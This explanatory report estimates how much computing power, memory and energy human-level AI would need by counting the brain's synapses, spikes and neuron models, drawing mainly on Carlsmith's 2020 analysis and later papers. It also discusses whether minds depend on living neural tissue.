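# How much computing power, memory and energy human-level AI needs, and whether it needs properties of living neural tissue

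## What is being estimated, and in what units

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does intellectual work about as well as people do. Most estimates of the computing hardware it would need start from the human brain, because the brain does this work and anatomists can count its parts. Such estimates go back at least to 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's capacity in bits per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, surveyed later estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with help from more than 30 experts. All of these estimates assume that a computer running a suitable program is enough. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold instead that a mind depends on properties of living neural tissue. If they are right, faster hardware will not help.

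### Speed, memory, bandwidth and power

Computers store most non-whole numbers as a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One addition, multiplication or similar step on two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (plural FLOPs). The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. In this report, 1e14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs 4e17 FLOP/s.

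This unit makes sense even if the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. We only have to assume that a computer doing enough of it could produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs.

Speed is only one of the things a computer can run short of. It also needs memory, in bytes, to hold the numbers it works on, and bandwidth, in bytes per second, to move them to where the arithmetic happens. And it needs electrical power, in watts. A model of a mouse brain shows how these come apart. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that such a model needs about 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single recent GPU can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The Blackwell Ultra, the GPU they use for comparison, holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would not fit. (On the companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same group put the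 speed at 5e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, fifty to a hundred times higher, with the same memory. The speed estimate is evidently the softer of the two.)

In his FLOP/s estimates, Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are plentiful enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. That is a fair way to isolate the arithmetic requirement, but you can't tell from a FLOP/s figure alone whether a particular machine would be sufficient.

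### Running a system and training it

Running compute is the computation a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total computation used to produce it. In machine learning, a program produces the system's behaviour by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting its stored numbers until the outputs are good. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. Because of this repetition, training takes far more computation than a single run. ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs, uses about 1e10 FLOPs on one image, and training it took about 1e19, a billion times as many.

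Running compute is usually measured as a rate (FLOP/s) and training compute as a total (FLOPs), but people often confuse the two. Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. A machine running at that speed performs about 3e22 FLOPs in a year. The speed alone doesn't determine whether training a system as capable as a person would take one year or ten thousand, because that also depends on how the system learns.

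AI forecasters use these numbers to estimate when hardware will be fast enough, by extrapolating its past improvement. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts this way. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain-like system as an input to estimates of the computing power needed to train one.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

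A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along one long fibre, the axon, whose ends meet other cells at junctions called synapses. At rest, the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane is around −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage jumps. This brief impulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a tiny gap and shift the voltage of the next neuron.

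A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and modellers usually represent this strength as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is a large part of how the brain learns. Brains also signal through slower chemicals that diffuse widely, direct electrical contacts and perhaps glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons. Researchers disagree about whether these other kinds of signalling add much to the computing power needed.

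The standard count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the brain also has about 84 billion other cells. The 86 billion figure rests on little data. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, on five elderly women, gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, and the ranges of the two samples did not overlap. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, still defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human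 brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

The disagreement over the number of neurons hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because 61 to 99 billion is a range of only a factor of 1.6 and the uncertainty about synapses is far larger. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 1e14 to 1e15, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Nobody has counted them all, so the total has to be calculated from samples. *On human nanoscale synaptome* uses a typical method. It multiplies the average number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Any error in the average therefore causes a proportional error in the total.

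Most of the estimates Carlsmith found for the brain's power use lie between 10 and 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a speculative paper about linking brains to computer networks, gives a range of 15 to 25 watts. The usual round figure is 20 watts, compared with 300 watts for a single Nvidia V100 GPU.

### Three questions that sound like one

"How much computing power would it take to match the brain?" can mean how much it would take to do what people do, to copy a brain, or to make something conscious. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

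Task performance means producing outputs as good as a human's from the same inputs, regardless of the method used. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, returning code that solves it. Another is reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer would, within a week.

Copying a brain requires more than reproducing its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, not necessarily by the same internal steps, while an emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can write in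 the diarist's voice and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

Much depends on the words "at a chosen level of detail". Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum on their website: nearly all the neurons, a wiring diagram accurate down to the synapse, a variety of cell types, and time steps short enough to follow spikes. Each cell may still be a point neuron, a model with no spatial structure that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. A model that meets this minimum is an emulation, though it may be a bad one. Experimenters have to measure separately how closely it matches the real brain.

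Functional equivalence is a more general notion. Two systems, or two parts of systems, are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs despite being made differently. A mechanical adding machine and a phone are functionally equivalent at addition. The idea applies at any scale. A chip would be functionally equivalent to a neuron if it took in the same signals and sent out exactly the same spikes. Replacing every neuron with such a chip would produce an emulation at the level of neurons. A machine that only gives the same answers as a certain person is equivalent to that person as a whole, and its parts need not correspond to anything in the person's head. In both cases, the equivalence holds over some range of inputs, and the diary model shows why it matters how wide that range is.

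A faithful emulation of a brain could do the brain's tasks, so hardware that can run the emulation is sufficient for the tasks. The tasks alone may need less computing power, though. For example, a V100 GPU performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, but emulating it transistor by transistor would take far more than that to produce the same calculations.

Consciousness, meaning whether the system has any experience at all, is a separate matter. Carlsmith's definition of task performance excludes it, along with moral status and the question of whether a copy of you would be you. A machine might do every human job and feel nothing. An estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain bears on consciousness only if carrying out the right internal steps also produces consciousness. People who believe consciousness is substrate-dependent reject that assumption. Substrate dependence is the claim that a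 mental capacity requires a particular material, such as living neural tissue, so on their view no number of FLOP/s is enough for consciousness.

### Why the brain shows what is enough and not what is necessary

Carlsmith explains the limits of his method with an analogy. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across the local river, where one bridge already stands. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but you don't know the minimum, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges. If the bridge is made of steel, you must first work out how many bricks it takes to replace a given amount of steel. Converting neurons into FLOP/s is more like the steel case.

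A sound estimate based on the brain is an upper limit on the minimum that human-level AI needs. The true minimum could be much lower, since evolution had to build brains that grow and feed themselves and could never redesign them from scratch. One of Carlsmith's advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expected little difference between the two for at least some tasks, those that the brain does almost optimally and that use most of its resources. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it. If Christiano is right, brain-based figures are more informative about the minimum than an upper limit alone would be.

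It is uncertain how much computation is enough to match a brain, because the answer depends on which biological details a model may leave out. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple neuron models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the full biochemical complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Neuroscience cannot yet provide either kind of evidence, so a good part of the disagreement between estimates comes from the estimators' different starting assumptions.

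Then there is the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain", which turns up constantly. How many bricks is a steel bridge equivalent to? The question has no answer until the person asking explains what they want to know. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings into four:

- **Task performance by any means.** This is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which some program could do the tasks. It is the cleanest meaning, but existing brains and AI systems are only indirect evidence about it.
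- **Task performance in a brain-like way.** Here somebody has to say how brain-like. Carlsmith's comparison is an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game "the way the chip does it", must you copy the transistors, or the logic gates they form, or just the overall architecture? Each choice gives a different number, and nothing about the chip picks one out.
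- **Task performance by a system that people could find.** This limits the field to systems that some specified kind of training or engineering would produce. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s of the first such systems humans actually build. It is the most useful meaning for forecasting and a hard one to estimate, since it depends on which research methods will work.
- **Other analogies with computers**, such as the number of operations per second that the brain performs. The trouble is what to count as an operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, and a count of one says nothing about why you should not have counted the other. Carlsmith thinks such analogies mostly collapse into one of the earlier meanings or raise fresh puzzles of their own.

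Authors seldom say which of these they mean. Carlsmith was not sure even about Moravec and Kurzweil, though the first meaning seemed to fit them best.

### Weak and strong emergence

People who doubt that a program could be enough sometimes say that the mind "emerges" from neural tissue. They could mean either of two claims, which have very different consequences for a computer model.

A traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This backward motion is weakly emergent, which means it is a property of the whole that follows from the parts and their interactions. It follows from how drivers brake and how closely they follow one another, so a programmer who gives simulated drivers realistic reactions will see jams creep backwards without having written any rule about jams. A strongly emergent property would not follow from the parts and their interactions,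 even in principle. The jam's motion would be strongly emergent if someone could know everything about every car, every driver and the road, and still be unable to derive it. Nobody thinks traffic is like that, and philosophers who take strong emergence seriously usually have consciousness in mind.

If human intelligence is weakly emergent, a good enough model of the neurons and their interactions will have it too. This is true however surprising the result is, since many things that nobody could predict by reasoning alone appear in simulations without being programmed in. The remaining questions are how good the model must be and how many FLOP/s that takes.

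If some mental property is strongly emergent, a model built only from the brain's parts and their interactions is not guaranteed to produce it, however fast it runs. The programmer would have to know some further law of nature and add it to the model. If the missing property affects which neurons fire, the model's activity will drift away from the brain's, and experimenters could in principle detect the difference. If it has no effect on firing, the model will do every task as well as the person does, and the only remaining doubt is whether it is conscious.

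## Estimates from counting synapses and nerve impulses

The most common way to estimate how much computing power it takes to match the brain is to count synaptic events. You multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each one receives per second, then by the number of FLOPs needed to compute one spike's effect on the receiving neuron. With 1e14 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the estimate is 1e14 FLOP/s, about what a single V100 GPU performs.

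This covers only the arrival of spikes. Neurons also respond to them, and change with experience, so Carlsmith adds three more budgets:

*Total FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike) + firing decisions + learning + other signals*

A firing decision is whatever process in a neuron determines, from its inputs, whether it spikes. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to synapses and cells. The last budget covers every other kind of signal in the brain.

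The formula leaves out nearly all of a cell's chemistry, which would take an impractical amount of computing power to include. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations, has estimated that simulating the human brain at the molecular level in real time would take about 4e29 FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that most of the chemistry can be left out because a process inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. Any functionally equivalent model of the cell is therefore good enough.

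This argument establishes which outputs a model has to get right, but not that computing them takes few operations. A calculation can be enormous even when its input and output are small. For example, finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of about 900 years on one processor core. Neurons presumably don't do this kind of calculation, but we need separate evidence that what they do is simple.

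### How often neurons fire

The synapse count is uncertain by about a factor of ten. The average firing rates used in published estimates of the brain's computing power vary more, from 0.1 to 200 spikes per second.

Recorded firing rates in living brains mostly lie between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, though some cells in slices of human cortex have averaged 338 when experimenters drove them to their limit. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume an average between 1 and 10. The recorded rates may be too high, because electrodes easily miss neurons that hardly ever fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense.

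In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie avoided the sampling problem by estimating how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. After every spike, the cell uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane. Releasing neurotransmitter and responding to it also take energy. Lennie took the cortex's energy supply, subtracted what it uses to keep cells alive and ready to fire, and worked out the average firing rate the remainder could support, given the energy each spike uses. He got 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike every six seconds. Even with values that all tend to understate the energy used per spike, he got only 0.94 spikes per second. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

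Lennie's figure depends on his estimate of how much energy a spike uses, and it applies only to the cortex, which holds less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Neurons elsewhere might fire faster. Still, for the true average to be 10 spikes per second, he would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, combined several kinds of evidence and guessed 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1. Multiplying his range by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second.

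### What one spike costs to compute

The simplest answer is one FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The program doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, but each incoming number is usually likened to a firing rate, which a real neuron would need several spikes to convey. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for adding the weight for each spike, instead of the 32 bits of a standard FLOP, because estimates of how finely a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage can vary mostly come to 7 bits or fewer.

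One complication with real synapses is that a spike doesn't always release neurotransmitter. The probability of release ranges from under 10% at some release sites to over 90% at others. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number, which takes little computation, and many models of neural networks ignore it altogether. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in some more complicated way.

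The other complication is that a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, as channels in the receiving membrane open and close. Two spikes that arrive close together can have a combined effect that neither would have alone, and a model that treats each effect as instantaneous may make the neuron fire at the wrong moment. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for modelling this rise and fall. Other experts thought a program could summarise it with little computation or leave it out.

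Carlsmith's budget is 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 with room to spare. The two ends of his range are then:

- **Low:** 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- **High:** 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

The computation assumed per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the estimates, and the synapse count and firing rate account for one each.

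### The decision to fire

We can also estimate the computing power needed by choosing a model of a single neuron and multiplying the computing power it takes to run by the number of neurons, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e11.

An integrate-and-fire model is a point neuron whose voltage resets after each spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, also treats the cell as a single point but has equations for the ion currents that produce the spike. The computing requirements below come from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, who also devised a popular model. Carlsmith relies on them but did not check them. The entry that needs the least computation, a ReLU, is the rule many artificial neurons use. It passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

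| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 1 ms | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2e17 |

More realistic neuron models don't always need more computation. Izhikevich objected that the simplest integrate-and-fire model can't reproduce some very common behaviour, such as the way many cortical neurons fire quickly at first under a steady input and then slow down. His own model can, with two equations and about the same number of FLOPs. Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and uses a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the tasks require, and he suspects that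 most computational neuroscientists with a view on this would agree. The main evidence against him is a deep network that imitates one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Scaled to the whole brain, that network would imply about 1e21 FLOP/s.

This range matches the one for synapses, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, because the FLOPs are counted differently. In the table above, a model neuron uses FLOPs at every step, a hundred to ten thousand times per second, even if nothing is happening, whereas a synapse uses them only when a spike arrives.

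### Counting events or counting time-steps

Suppose a simulation also updates every synapse at each time step, instead of only when a spike arrives. At one step per millisecond, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, compared with 1e13 to 1e15 when counting spikes. This is 1,000 times more updates for a synapse that receives one spike per second, and 10,000 times more for one that receives a spike every ten seconds. Shortening the step to 0.1 milliseconds increases the number of updates another tenfold.

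Experts count computation at synapses either per time-step or per spike. Markram counts it per time-step, as did Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who ran a large simulation of the cortex in 2009, updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

The disagreement is about whether a program can wait until the next spike to calculate what has happened at a synapse since the last one. If the synapse's strength stays the same, there is nothing to compute. If some quantity fades at a known rate, the program can wait for the next spike and then calculate in a few operations how far it has faded. The program has to follow the synapse step by step only if what happens there depends on other changing conditions, such as the local voltage or the surrounding chemistry. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse of fixed strength needs no computation between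 spikes, and he warns that the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude if he is wrong.

Counting events seems the better way to estimate how much computation would be enough in principle, because nearly all the operations in a clock-driven simulation only check that nothing has happened. Counting time-steps may be closer to what a machine would have to do in practice, because much AI hardware multiplies by zero instead of skipping the operation, though some newer chips are designed to skip such operations.

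The same choice could greatly reduce the computation needed for firing decisions. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all the spikes for that period together. Sarpeshkar counts a firing decision only when the neuron fires, and allows 1,200 FLOPs for it, enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1e11 neurons would then need 1.2e13 to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than if the model ran continuously.

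There is also no agreed length for a time-step. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods of calculation, simulations of some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons produced the wrong rhythms unless the steps were very small. Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example of such a step. Chris Eliasmith, who builds brain models that recognise handwritten digits and continue number sequences, typically uses steps of 1 millisecond.

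### Learning

The estimates so far treat the strength of each synapse as fixed. In the brain, some changes in synapse strength last less than a second and others last far longer. Neurons also become more or less excitable, and they grow and lose synapses. People can learn a new trade, so an estimate that covers everything they do has to include the computation for learning. An estimate for a task an adult already knows, like tying a shoelace, could ignore most of these changes.

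Modeling the growth of new synapses probably takes little computation because such growth is rare. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. A synapse that receives 0.1 spikes per second receives about 120,000 in that time. If human brains replace one synapse in twenty every two weeks, about 2.4 million spikes arrive for every replacement. A program could use two million FLOPs on each replacement and still use fewer than the lowest estimate for processing spikes.

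Changes in strength are the difficult part. Researchers have proposed several rules for them, with very different costs:

- **Hebbian rules** strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, sometimes with a reward signal as well. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.
- **Gradient descent**, the standard way to train artificial networks, works out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. This takes a backward pass through the network that costs about as much as the forward one, so it roughly doubles the total.
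- **Benna and Fusi's model** (2016) gives each synapse several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times the cost of a model with one number per synapse.
- **Second-order methods** also take account of how quickly the slope of the error changes. Their cost per step grows as a polynomial in the size of the network, which would be enormous for a brain, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

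Three of the scientists he consulted, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured roughly doubling, a small change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain follows, or whether it is on the list. People learn many things from far fewer examples than artificial networks need, which suggests that researchers are missing something. It is also unclear which figure to double. A learning rule that acts only when a spike arrives can act 1e13 to 1e15 times per second. If the rule requires continuous tracking of the chemistry at each synapse, the count returns to 1e17 or 1e18 updates per second, before multiplying by the number of operations per update. Continuous tracking may be necessary because one well-known form of learning at synapses depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Even a synapse that rarely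 changes strength may need constant monitoring to determine when it should. Kording also suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses.

Lennie's energy figures offer a rough check on how much computing learning might add. About 54% of the energy used by the cortex goes to keeping neurons at their resting voltage, producing spikes and recovering from them. Less than half is left for learning and everything else, so if computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the estimate. This is suggestive, but there is little reason to think that a joule used for learning does the same amount of computing as a joule used for a spike.

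Of the main estimates, the one for learning is the weakest, because biologists know neither how many updates occur nor what each one involves. To estimate how many spikes arrive at synapses, they can at least measure the number of synapses and the average firing rate and multiply the two.

### Other signals, and Carlsmith's verdict

The remaining signals come from slower chemicals, electrical contacts, glia and the weak electric fields around active cells. Some of them surely matter, since drugs that act on them have noticeable effects, but they may add little to the computing power needed. A chemical that diffuses through a patch of tissue over several seconds may change how thousands of neurons behave, but a program might represent it with one number updated once a second. Carlsmith found that each of these mechanisms was slower than ordinary spikes, less precisely aimed, no more common,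 or less clearly relevant to tasks. His best guess is that together they don't change the total much.

He therefore puts the whole formula, including learning, at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He compares this with three other methods: scaling up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, setting an upper bound from the brain's energy use, and reasoning from how much information its parts exchange. He gives the counting method the most weight. Overall, he concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match human task performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that this requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

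These probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgements. He trained as a philosopher, and he says the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. Several of them admitted that views on this question, sometimes including their own, depend a good deal on gut feeling or on the tradition a scientist was trained in.

According to Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), faster firing, finer timing or more complicated neurons could push the computing power needed above his range. It could fall below the range if many neurons carry the same information, so that a program could model them as a group, or if evolution left a lot of inefficiency that an engineer could remove. He finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but concedes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that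 it is necessary.

### Older estimates and their assumptions

John von Neumann's 1958 estimate counted neurons, not synapses. He assumed that each of 1e10 neurons receives about 14 distinct impressions per second, or 1.4e11 bits per second in total. Most later authors multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate. They include the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar. The estimates use different units (bits, "operations", "calculations" and FLOPs), so the results in the last column are only roughly comparable.

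| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each synapse | Operations per spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 1e16 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 1e13 | 10 | 1/64 | 1e12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 1e17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e14 | 200 | 1,000 | 1e19 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4e14 | 5 | about 50 | 6e16 |
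| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1e13 to 1e17 |

Some of the arithmetic is loose. Mead's figures multiply to 1e17, not the 1e16 he gave. Sarpeshkar's 50 operations are an average, his total divided by the number of synaptic events, and include his allowances for learning and firing.

Most of the spread comes from the first two columns, synapse count and firing rate. The synapse counts differ by a factor of 1,000 between Freitas and Mead, and the firing rates by a factor of 2,000 between Carlsmith's low end and Kurzweil. Four of the eight estimates assume between one and five operations per spike. Freitas assumes less than one because he packs 64 bits into one operation. The clearest exception to the pattern is Kurzweil's estimate, which rose from 2e16 to 1e19 in six years almost entirely because he allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for the way inputs interact on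 a neuron's dendrites. He offered the later figure as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality.

Several of these results fall near 1e16, but they don't independently confirm each other. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil did in 1999, and Kurzweil assumed twenty times as many spikes, so the differences largely cancelled. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Merkle's estimate falls to between 1e14 and 1e15 and Kurzweil's to between 1e13 and 1e14. All the estimates in the table also assume that synaptic events are the right thing to count. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins instead and got 1e21 calculations per second.

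### High and middling figures in recent papers

Firing rates remain a problem for these estimates. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) proposes that the brain stores and processes information in small clusters of neurons, and estimates its computing power at 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. The top of that range is 17 times the top of Carlsmith's.

Ma and Guo's formula is nearly the same as Carlsmith's. They treat each spike as the sum of the neuron's inputs, at one FLOP per synapse, which makes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike. They multiply this by 86 billion neurons and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. That rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the brief pause it needs after each spike, and the formula applies it to every neuron at once. In one of their own simulations, with every neuron connected to every other, the cells fired at only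 about 340 spikes per second. Lennie's 2003 paper, which Ma and Guo cite for the brain's energy use, estimates that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would require more energy than the whole brain normally receives. With 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, their formula gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, almost exactly Carlsmith's range at one FLOP per spike.

The higher figure in their abstract, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, is an estimate of the brain's storage capacity divided by the time it takes to run through it. The storage estimate assumes that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, 5.4e-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Spikes last about a millisecond, so this figure deserves even less weight than the first.

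Papers that only need a single number for the brain's computing power tend to choose one from the middle of the literature. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s, from a range of 1e15 to 1e17, to express the world's potential computing power in human brains. If all the energy humanity uses went into computing at present efficiency, it would support about 2e25 FLOP/s, or 2 billion brains. Sharma describes 1e15 as roughly the result of counting only the spikes that cross synapses. That count gives 1e13 to 1e15 at the firing rates Lennie's argument allows, so the lowest figure in Sharma's range equals Carlsmith's highest for the same quantity. Using Carlsmith's 1e15 instead of 1e16 would raise the total from 2 billion brains to 20 billion.

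## Experiments and models of what a single neuron computes

A pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs along its branching dendrites. The counting method leaves out this structure and treats each neuron as a single point that needs little computation. If the dendrites do enough computing of their own, Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is too low.

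### How dendrites combine inputs

A point neuron adds up its inputs, so the effect of two spikes together is the sum of their separate effects. Dendrites don't always add inputs this way, because some channels in their membranes respond to voltage. One is the NMDA receptor, found at many excitatory synapses. It passes much current only if neurotransmitter has reached it and the voltage around it has already risen, because a magnesium ion blocks the channel at the resting voltage. A single spike arriving at a quiet branch therefore produces little current through it. When many synapses on one branch are active at about the same time, each raises the voltage for the others, more receptors become unblocked, and the branch produces a large, lasting jump in voltage called an NMDA spike. The same inputs scattered over the whole dendritic tree might not produce one.

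The simplest model of this treats each branch as a small unit that adds its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The cell body then adds the branches' outputs. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least these two layers to predict what a pyramidal neuron does.

A two-layer neuron needn't take much more computation than a point neuron. The program still adds each spike once, to the total for its branch, and the only extra work is applying a curve to each branch's total. Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that a model of a human cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat cell. If a program uses 10 FLOPs on each of 25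 branches every millisecond, it needs 250,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2.5e16 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, which is inside Carlsmith's range.

### A recording from human cortex

Almost everything neuroscientists knew about active dendrites came from rodents until Gidon et al. (2020) recorded from living slices of human cortex for *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. They attached electrodes to both the cell body and the dendrite and imaged the cells under a microscope (Neuroscience News, *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power*). They found a kind of dendritic spike that nobody had described before. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the spike continued when they kept sodium out of the dendrite and stopped when they blocked calcium, so it evidently depends on calcium.

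An ordinary spike is the same size however strong the input that triggers it, but these calcium spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold, and they shrank as the input grew. If a dendrite has two groups of inputs, X and Y, each just strong enough to trigger a spike, either group alone produces a large spike, but both together produce a small one. The dendrite therefore responds strongly to X or Y alone but not to both, a function called "exclusive or". A point neuron can't compute this function, because if X and Y each exceed the threshold on their own, their sum exceeds it too. Computer scientists usually use a network with more than one layer to compute it.

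The researchers demonstrated this "exclusive or" only in the dendrite, and only in a computer model built from their recordings. In the same scheme, the cell body acts as a plain "or", so the dendrite's output doesn't reach other neurons unchanged. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in a news item that ECN Berlin reposted that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, and that information was lacking on how they work when the whole brain is active.

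The finding rules out the point neuron as a full description of these cells, but it hardly changes the estimate of computing power. A program can imitate the calcium spike in a few FLOPs, using a curve that rises and then falls. It needs substantial computing power only if it has to track very many such interactions at once, each depending on exactly where and when the inputs arrive.

### A deep network that copies one cell

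Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a whole cell is by how large an artificial network has to be to copy it. They began with an easy case, an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single unit between its inputs and its output copied it almost perfectly.

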